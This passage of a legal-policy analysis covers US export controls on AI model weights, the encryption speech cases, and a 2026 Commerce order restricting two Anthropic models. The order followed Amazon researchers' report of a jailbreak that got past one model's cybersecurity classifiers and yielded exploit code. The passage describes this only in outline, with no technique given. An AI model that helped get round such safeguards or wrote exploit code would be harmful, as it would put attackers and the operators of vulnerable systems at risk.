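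Finkle's complaint about gaming computers does not apply to 4E091, which covered only weights that took enormous clusters to produce. BIS observed that developers kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves, so the entry would have interrupted little existing trade. Oxman's warning does apply to the foreign direct product rule, because a foreign developer that must get US permission before sharing its own model has a reason to buy its next chips elsewhere, if it can find good ones. The text also gives some support to his complaint about haste. Besides the conflicting presumptions, section 734.9(l) refers readers to the review policy for chips instead of the one for weights.

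The Trump administration adopted much of the industry's argument. Commerce said in May 2025 that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier" status. The European Commission welcomed the change; only some EU member states had been on the list. These arguments were also mainly about chips, and the administration dropped the control on weights along with the rest of the rule.

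### How the control ended

In May 2025 the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the diffusion rule and promised to repeal and replace it later. Accounts of the rule often say, wrongly, that the government repealed it that month. ABC News reported at the time that Commerce "has rescinded" it, and the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent told its clients the same in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Commerce's own wording made the mistake easy to make. On its website the department "announced" a rescission, while the PDF version of the same press release said that it had "initiated" one.

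The replacement took a year and a half, and until it came into force, 4E091 formally remained law. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. If so, it fell under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule.

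GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) sets out Commerce's two main defences. The first, which cited a test that courts use, was that the press release only began a process and was not a final decision. GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not final, but found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was complete in itself. It added that the courts' test concerns when a private party can sue and has no bearing on congressional oversight.

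Commerce also argued that it was only using its enforcement discretion, as the Justice Department did when it decided in 2018 to prosecute more illegal border crossings. GAO replied that the prosecution policy had not changed the underlying legal duties, whereas Commerce had set aside a set of licensing duties for everyone and had said that doing so had a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

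On 12 May 2026, GAO therefore concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress. On this view, the policy had operated for a year without meeting the legal condition for taking effect. The decision did not revive enforcement. Companies had to make what the law firm Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions" about compliance. An exporter that ignored 4E091 was relying on a press release, which a later administration could have reversed without writing a new regulation.

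An interim final rule on remote access to chips, effective 19 November 2026, formally ended the diffusion rule. It removed ECCN 4E091 (the control on model weights), the foreign direct product rule in section 734.9(l) and License Exception AIA, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). According to the new rule, the old one had "never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The control on weights was in the regulations for 22 months, and was still there in June 2026 when Commerce used an is-informed letter against two Anthropic models. A future administration that wants such a control will have to issue it again, but could do so quickly because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first.

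### What the control could have prevented

There is no record of 4E091 being enforced, so it can only be judged on its design. It would have worked best against deliberate transfers by law-abiding companies, such as a developer selling a copy of its best model to a foreign government's data centre, or a cloud company moving a copy to a cheaper site. BIS could have stopped either transfer or required better security, and most companies with American business would have complied.

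The control would have done much less about theft, since a foreign intelligence service would copy weights without applying for a licence. BIS did address this risk, since fewer copies abroad would have left thieves with fewer targets, and the AIA exception required security for the copies that remained. But the conditions applied only to exported weights. A developer could have kept the same file on a poorly protected server in California without breaking the rule, so security at developers' American sites was left to other law or to the developers themselves. The exemption for permanent employees also meant that licensing offered no check on most insiders. That exemption was probably right, since a licence requirement based on nationality would have burdened many honest researchers and missed disloyal Americans.

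The control also did not address harm done through ordinary access to a model. An attacker abroad who used a closed model over the internet would not have received its weights, so 4E091 would not have applied.

The exclusion for published weights left a larger gap. BIS would presumptively have refused a developer a licence to send a closed model's weights to a single well-guarded company in Warsaw, but the developer could have posted the same weights on a public website without a licence. BIS accepted this because it judged that the benefits of open models currently outweighed their risks, which it promised to keep monitoring.

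## When weights are published openly: the limits of export control

The EAR's general exclusion for published technology and software remained in effect after ECCN 4E091 ended. That exclusion and a related one for fundamental research largely determine what export law can do about a developer who wants to give a model away.

### What the two exclusions cover

Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, unclassified technology or software is outside the Export Administration Regulations once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website open to the public is enough. The exclusion also covers an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to foreign journal editors, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends it to become public once accepted.

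The words about further dissemination matter for open-weight models because many come with a licence. A licence that forbids users to pass on copies fails the test on its face. A download page that turns some applicants away may fail it too. Mondaq similarly notes that whether 4E091 excluded an open-weight model depended on the model's licence terms. A licence that forbids only certain uses, such as designing weapons, is a harder case because it limits what people may do with the file, not who may have it.

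BIS titled the second exclusion, section 734.8, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. It applies before publication, if the researchers intend to publish the work and are free to do so. Fundamental research means science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A short delay to protect a patent does not forfeit the exclusion, but once an institution decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so a company cannot use it to give controlled technology to a foreign research team.

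### Why research escapes control

Section 734.8 reflects a policy that President Reagan adopted in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was gathering military technology from American universities. The directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), cites a National Academy of Sciences study which found that a great deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through open scientific communication. Six days later, a White House statement (1985) mentioned widespread concern that technology controls could restrain the free exchange of science.

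The directive keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency is supposed to classify the work, and to make that decision before awarding the grant.

This protection has limits. NSDD-189 allows other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export control rests on a statute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on the directive, warned that the text and its cover memorandum left officials a loophole. The directive also covers only federally funded research, which it contrasts with industrial development and production. Section 734.8 has no funding condition, so a company's laboratory can rely on it. But training a frontier model for sale looks more like the industrial work the directive left out.

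Both exclusions also have a practical reason. A licence requirement for public information would burden every honest researcher and website but would not stop a foreign intelligence service from downloading the file. Neither reason prevents BIS from changing the rules, since a president can withdraw a directive and BIS can amend its own regulations, but the Constitution may be a firmer limit.

### One release, step by step

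Suppose an American company has trained a model and plans to post the weights on a public website on 1 March.

In February the weights are subject to the EAR, because a plan to publish them next month does not make them "published". Section 734.8 excludes them only if the training was fundamental research. A university group that always meant to release its model has a good claim to that exclusion, but a company that has been selling access to the model while guarding the weights has a poor one. If the company sends an early copy to a foreign cloud host to prepare for launch day, that is an export. With 4E091 gone, though, the company will usually only need to check who the host is.

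On 1 March the company uploads the weights, and people in other countries download them. The company needs no licence because the weights stop being subject to the EAR when they become public, even though this is an export in the ordinary sense. The definitions in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* support this reading. They expressly define "export" to include making code available on a website that people abroad can reach, but only for encryption software. Under an official question-and-answer supplement in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), publishing a research paper was likewise not subject to the EAR, even if its government grant required clearance before publication, though an author who ignored the grant's terms might face penalties under other laws.

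The exclusion for published material is most open to challenge when the government acts before the release. BIS could send the company an is-informed letter and then argue that the upload is itself an export of an item that is still controlled. The company would reply that section 734.7 requires only that the file be available to the public, not that the company had permission to publish it. The company probably has the better reading of the text, but few general counsels would want to test it after receiving such a letter.

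After the release, BIS has no power to require licences for downloads or make other websites remove their copies. If the company takes the file down, that probably does not restore control, because the weights have already "been made available". BIS still has some power over what people do with the model. A firm that fine-tunes the weights privately creates a new, unpublished file, which is subject to the EAR. The chips that run the model may need export licences. Section 744.6 of the EAR also restricts what Americans may do to support foreign weapons programmes, so an engineer who helped a foreign missile programme use the model could break the law even though the model is public.

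### What the courts held on encryption

In the 1990s the US government required licences to export encryption software because such software made foreign communications harder for American intelligence agencies to read. Three programmers and academics challenged the rules under the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

Philip Karn asked the State Department whether export controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book with printed source code, and later asked about a diskette containing the same code. The department did not restrict the book's export but classed the diskette as a "defense article", the same legal category as tanks and body armour. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the department. Judge Charles Richey held that the arms export statute barred courts from reviewing the designation. He could still review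 Karn's constitutional claim, but he rejected it because the rule was content-neutral, meaning it did not target the ideas in the code, and passed the fairly lenient test for such rules.

Daniel Bernstein wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department told him that he needed a licence for the code, for instructions in English and, at first, for his academic paper. President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, but the licensing requirement remained.

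Bernstein won in the U.S. District Court in San Francisco, which struck down Commerce's rules in 1997 because they treated encryption differently from other software. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the judgment two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), on somewhat narrower grounds. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed, but the majority held that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could not remove constitutional protection. It found the licensing scheme to be an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, applications referred to the president had no deadline, and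 applicants could not go to court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. Unlike the *Bernstein* majority, it said courts should weigh the code's function when they judge the regulation. The government can then restrict code if it proves that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". The court accepted that national security could sometimes outweigh free speech, and sent the case back to the lower court.

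None of the three cases produced a final ruling that binds the whole country. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion on 30 September 1999 for rehearing by a larger panel, and the government announced new rules before the rehearing, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Camp's *Code as Speech* records that Karn's case also went back to a lower court because the law had changed. Lawyers often cite *Bernstein* for the rule that code is speech, but the opinion is now only persuasive authority. *Junger* is the stronger precedent, and it gives the government more room to regulate.

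### How the encryption rules changed

*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) on 14 January 2000, let anyone post encryption source code without a licence or a review, as long as the code was publicly available and users did not have to pay a fee or royalty for products made with it. The change was partly meant to accommodate open-source software, according to the copy of the rule kept by the EFF (2000), a digital-rights group. Anyone posting code still had to give the government written notice of its internet address, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2000).

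BIS's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) relaxed the rules again by removing some published object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the EAR. In 2021 BIS dropped the notice requirement for most published source code but kept it for non-standard cryptography. The government thus chose to give up most of its control over published encryption in stages, under pressure from lawsuits it might have lost.

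### Gun files and the arms regulations

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, are stricter. They exempt information in the "public domain", but the department holds that a person needs authorisation before posting controlled technical data online. Someone who posts without it cannot then argue that the data became public.

The department applied this view in 2013 to Defense Distributed, a Texas company that had posted files for making a pistol on a 3D printer. The company took the files down and sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court voted two to one against letting it repost them while the case continued, without deciding whether the files were protected speech. The department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of a group of states, ruling that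 the government had not properly explained its change of position.

In January 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the ITAR to the EAR, where files for making them would have been free to publish. BIS therefore added an exception to section 734.7. Under that exception, software or technology for producing certain firearms stays under the EAR even after someone posts it online, if it is in an electronic format and ready for a machine to use. An appeals court let the transfer go ahead in 2021, again without ruling on free speech.

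| What someone posts online | Position under export law |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software or technology, including model weights | Outside the EAR once public |
| Encryption source code | Posting counts as an export, but public code that meets BIS's conditions is outside the EAR |
| Files ready for a machine to make certain firearms | Still subject to the EAR, so posting may need a licence |
| Technical data on the US Munitions List | The State Department requires authorisation first |

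A general-purpose model is unlikely to fall under the ITAR. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a commercial model offered to hundreds of millions of users is not a defence article. A model that a contractor trained on missile designs might well be one, and the contractor could then need the State Department's authorisation before publishing it openly.

### Whether weights are speech

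A court that followed *Junger* would first ask whether publishing weights communicates anything. Source code was an easy case because programmers write it for each other as well as for computers. Nobody writes weights, and a person who reads the file learns almost nothing from it. On this view weights resemble object code, on which the *Bernstein* majority expressly gave no opinion. The government would add that people almost always download weights to run them, so releasing them is closer to shipping a machine than to publishing its design.

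Weights can reasonably be defended as speech even though people cannot read them directly. Researchers use software to study weights and find out how models represent facts or why they fail, and an astronomer's raw data are just as unreadable without a computer. Publishing a model also lets others check its developer's claims in a way that a paper alone does not. The court in *Junger* compared source code to a musical score, which is protected even though most people cannot read it. The Supreme Court also said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacies' prescription data, that creating and distributing information is speech.

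If government lawyers tried to defeat a free-speech claim by telling a court that weights are mere machine instructions, they would undermine the government's power to stop a foreign employee from copying them, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, which the EAR treat as a kind of information.

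A court would probably give the publication of weights some constitutional protection, though less than it gives source code, and then examine the particular rule closely. A narrow ban supported by evidence of a serious danger could survive under *Junger*. An open-ended licensing scheme would be more likely to fail, because the faults the Ninth Circuit found in 1999 remain. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) still exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review. So the Constitution probably does not require BIS to keep all of section 734.7 for weights, but it does limit what BIS could replace it with.

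### The Berman Amendment

The president might try sanctions law instead. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets him block transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. But the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars him from using the Act to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The examples in the statute include publications, films, photographs, compact discs and news feeds.

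Finished weights on a public website fit these words fairly well, because they are information in a digital format and the list of examples is not exhaustive. Unlike weights, however, every example on the list is something a person reads, watches or listens to. The amendment also contains an exception for some items controlled under an older export statute. Congress repealed most of that statute in 2018, so it is unclear how far the exception now reaches.

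A model's outputs, such as an essay or a picture, look more like the listed examples. But the Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, reads the amendment as protecting only materials that already exist at the time of the transaction. Weights finished last year would pass that test, but a reply generated after a customer sends a prompt would not. Courts have sometimes read the amendment more broadly. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it to block restrictions on the video app TikTok because they would have stopped users from exchanging videos. The judges were protecting the content the app carried, and did not hold that its software was informational material.

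Whether the amendment also limits BIS is disputed. The Harvard Law Review describes it as a limit on IEEPA that the EAR lack. The regulations do lack it, but section 4813(b) of the ECRA bars BIS from using the Act to control items that this part of IEEPA protects. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the June 2026 order against Anthropic and argued that the model was informational material. If a court accepted that argument for a closed model, BIS would find it very hard to control a published one.

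### Keeping, narrowing or adding conditions to the exclusion

The government has so far chosen not to change the exclusion. Executive Order 14110 called for a study of open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published its report in July 2024. The agency judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

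The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open-weight models, while letting developers decide whether to release them. In 2026 the government ruled out mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409 and removed 4E091, the control on model weights, without replacing it. The R Street Institute considers the June letter to Anthropic a breach of that policy because, in its view, the letter amounted to the compulsory preclearance that the order had ruled out. Open-weight developers can rely on the exclusion as it stands, but the June letter suggests that general policy statements offer less protection.

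Keeping the exclusion for published weights avoids a constitutional dispute and lets outside researchers and small firms work on advanced models. An American control would also achieve little if equally capable weights were available from China. The drawback is that a single developer makes an irreversible decision for everyone. If a published model turned out to help significantly with biological weapons, the 2024 marginal-risk test would have identified the danger too late.

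BIS could instead narrow the exclusion for the most dangerous models, using the firearms exception as a template. It would add a paragraph to section 734.7 keeping certain weights under the EAR after publication, create a list entry that requires a licence for them, and define posting them as an export, as it does for encryption. The threshold should depend on tested capability rather than training compute, and should exempt any model no more capable than those already public, as Note 2 to 4E091 was meant to do.

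Developers would object that tests before release cannot predict what users will add through fine-tuning, and that the best research groups might move abroad. They would also cite the 1997 *Bernstein* decision, since BIS would again be singling out one kind of software. A rule with published criteria, a short deadline and a prompt hearing before a judge would avoid most of what troubled the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein*. But developers would still need a licence to publish, and the government would need strong evidence of the particular danger. In 2024 it said it did not have that evidence.

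A duty to give notice would be a lighter requirement. It could follow the encryption rule, in which BIS made notice a condition of releasing code from the EAR. But that rule accepted notice at the moment of posting, so officials learned where a file was only when it was too late to act. For weights, BIS could require notice and a test copy 30 days before publication, the maximum under the voluntary scheme of 2026. Officials could then test the model, warn the operators of vulnerable networks and try to persuade the developer to wait.

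Open-source developers would reply that even 30 days is a long time, and that small groups often publish new versions every few weeks. A capability threshold would exempt most of them. A more serious objection is that BIS could answer a notice with an is-informed letter, which would turn the duty to notify into a licensing system without any of the safeguards. To prevent that, the rule would need to say that the developer may publish when the period ends unless a court orders otherwise. With that guarantee, a notice rule is the most defensible of the three changes, though it would not stop a developer who insisted on publishing a dangerous model.

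## Cutting off access to a running model: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Export controls mostly do not cover model weights once a developer publishes them. They also do not obviously cover selling access to a model, because the weights stay on the developer's own servers while prompts come in and replies go out. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Rozenshtein describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

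### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for general use and came with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

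Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a suit over the order.

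The letter did not require Anthropic to shut anything down, and Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and applying for a licence for each foreigner among hundreds of millions of users was impractical. It disabled both models for everyone that night and left its other models running. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the models, also lost access.

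Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day after that. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June in a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos without a licence to organisations named in an annex, and to both their foreign employees and its own. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The controls on Fable remained in place. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

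A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the controls, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Accounts differ on whether the letter also lifted all restrictions on Mythos. S&P Global wrote in mid-July that the agency had "partially reversed" the restriction, which was true of the second letter but not of the third. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Lutnick announced on 30 June that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence any longer. The confusion probably arose because Anthropic still limited Mythos to selected organisations, as it had from the start, and said it would coordinate with the government before adding more.

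### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government has never published its evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of its side, which Rozenshtein summarises. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, added a little in testimony to a House committee in July. Anthropic gave its version on the night of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and a fuller one on 30 June.

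| Point in dispute | Sacks and the government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak produced | The "operability of a cyber weapon" | A few minor software flaws and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one |
| Whether other models could do the same | No published comparison | Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code |
| What happened before the letter | Officials asked Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it, and Anthropic refused | The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release |
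| What the danger was | Use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern | Officials gave no specific details in the letter and only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak |

Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself, and it had a lot of money at stake. Its first statement also left out the exploit code. But the comparison was specific and easy to check. The models that matched Fable included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. If the results are right, foreign attackers cut off from Fable could still use other models to do everything the Amazon report had shown Fable could do.

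Officials may have been worried about what the report implied. Only the safeguards separated Fable from Mythos, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A small hole in those safeguards might have led to a larger one. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable, but that someone probably would.

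This worry does not explain why the letter covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to selected partners. Reported concerns about Chinese access fit Mythos better. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reports that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but notes that they rest on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. Semafor reported a similar concern about a partner with Chinese links, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company.

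Anthropic fixed the reported problem by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also says that researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why the jailbreak warranted an emergency order.

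### The two legal grounds in the letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in an analysis on Mondaq. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

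The military-intelligence rule has the simpler procedure. BIS can apply it through an "is-informed" letter, and Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application involves. The difficulty is the breadth of the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials normally use these letters to restrict dealings with particular buyers, often in China. Lutnick's letter applied to a Canadian programmer and a British government laboratory. According to the Harvard Law Review, he also did not say which military-intelligence uses the models served.

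The government's best answer is that a buyer in a friendly country can pass an item on. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Singapore, or connect through a server in France, so a licence requirement for China alone would have been easy to evade. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation refers to "specific" exports, and BIS would have to explain how every use by every foreigner counts as specific.

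The provision on emerging technology, section 4817, has no list of countries, so it suits a worldwide control better, but Commerce may not have followed the procedure for using it. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that they said the law requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's testimony suggests that it had not. His defence that is-informed letters need no interagency review is reasonable for section 744.22 but does not address section 4817. The government might argue that the power to impose "interim" controls exists for cases too urgent for the full process. Without that argument, Lutnick had not met the conditions for using section 4817, and section 744.22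 was too narrow for the order.

### Whether a model is "technology"

Both grounds also require something to control. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of an item, and the EAR use the word "required" instead. A missile engine blueprint, for example, is technology because someone needs it to build the engine. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never said what Fable and Mythos were needed to develop, produce or use.

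Commerce could plausibly argue that the weights are information needed to run the model. The order would then be legally sound as applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. The January 2025 diffusion rule had controlled only weights and did not restrict ordinary access. Lutnick named the "Mythos or Fable models" as a whole and so treated the running service as the controlled item, which Commerce had not done before.

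The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models" among its examples. Mayer Brown argues that this isn't evidence that the definition covers AI models, because the word has been there since at least 1996 and had nothing to do with AI.

### Whether answering a prompt is a "release"

Suppose a German engineer living in Boston asks Fable to explain a tax form. She is a foreign person inside the United States, so the government has to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code to her. A release occurs under the EAR when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology in it, or receives the technology in an oral or written exchange.

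A user who asks Fable about taxes sees the answer but not the model's weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. The Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a reply from Fable as a release of Fable.

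Section 734.13(a)(2) of the EAR strengthens this argument by expressly excluding object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule. A foreign employee can therefore run a controlled program at her desk in Boston without causing a deemed export. Using a model through a website gives her even less, because she receives no copy of the model.

If the engineer moves back to Berlin, the deemed-export rule no longer applies, and the government has to show that something controlled left the country. Three advisory opinions in which BIS answered companies' questions about cloud computing make that harder.

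- In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered services that let customers store data or run programs on someone else's computers. It concluded that providing computing capacity is not itself subject to the EAR, as long as the provider does not send the customer controlled software or technology.
- In January 2011 it took up "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", the title in BIS's own list of *Advisory opinions*. It decided that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export when its foreign network administrators can see customers' data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data.
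- In November 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) dealt with online shops whose customers use an application in the cloud without downloading it. The lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014) reads the three opinions together as allowing companies to provide software as a service to users abroad without an export licence.

The application in the 2014 opinion closely resembles a closed AI model. In both cases, a customer abroad gets full use of a program that stays on the provider's computers.

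Advisory opinions are weaker than regulations, and these addressed "a limited range of scenarios", as Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) said of the first two. BIS could argue that a general-purpose model is unlike a spreadsheet program and change its position. But companies have relied on the opinions for years, and all three were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter. A court that reached the question would expect BIS to explain the change, but Lutnick's letter to one company gave no explanation.

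In January 2026 the House also acted as though BIS lacked this power when it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items under the EAR. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that existing law does not go that far. The bill is only modest evidence of this, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency already has, and one chamber cannot settle what an earlier Congress meant.

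### Dangerous answers and copied models

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, based on the model's answers. If a foreigner asks for a working program to break into a bank and the model writes one, the reply may itself be technology, because it contains information for making or using an item that the EAR control. The model would clearly have released that reply.

The cloud opinions do not rule out this argument. A National Law Review article on the 2014 opinion warned providers that they could export technology even when they sent the customer no software. BIS had explained in 2009 that technology could take the form of manuals, plans, instructions or consulting services. An AI model that guides a user through an attack provides a service quite like consulting.

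But this theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. The theory covers only answers that contain controlled information, and most of Fable's answers don't. An order based on it could have barred Anthropic from giving foreigners specified kinds of exploit code, and Anthropic could have tried to comply by adjusting its classifiers. Lutnick did not mention particular answers or say which controlled items they would help to make. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

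Commerce could make a different argument based on distillation, that access amounts to release if a determined user can end up with something like the model. In distillation, a rival sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities in this way.

The Harvard Law Review answers with the comparison to object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, but the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a release of the source code. The comparison is fair but not exact, because distillation does not recover the original weights. The rival gets different weights that behave similarly, which makes it harder to say that Anthropic "revealed" its technology,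 though the rival may not care about the difference.

Distillation also takes far more queries than an ordinary customer sends. A control designed to prevent it would limit the volume of use, or require developers to identify their heaviest users and look for groups of coordinated accounts. It would not need to cut off foreign users who send only a few queries a day.

The order was probably lawful for foreign employees with direct access to the weights, if weights count as technology and either ground in the letter was available. For ordinary users, the government's case was weak. Treasury's sanctions powers fit services better and already cover some cloud services to Russia. But the Berman Amendment limits those powers by protecting informational materials, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

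### Challenging an export order

An export control order based on a weak legal theory may still survive in court. People who challenge a federal agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside actions that are arbitrary, unlawful or unsupported by evidence. But 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts the government's functions under ECRA from the APA's judicial review provisions.

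Courts can still hear two kinds of claim. One is that an order violates the Constitution. The judge in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon said in July that the government's position seemed at odds with the First Amendment, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A developer might argue that an export order also punished it for its views.

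A court can also consider whether officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them. But the Supreme Court held in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims succeed only when an agency acts contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. Showing that the agency misread the word "release" in its own regulation might not be enough. A company would have a more promising complaint if the agency had skipped a procedure that ECRA requires. The company could also defy the letter and argue, if the government tried to punish it, that it had exported nothing, but few boards would risk a criminal conviction to test the law.

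One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so they would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to tell which users the order covered. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It claimed that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA and violated the emergency-powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

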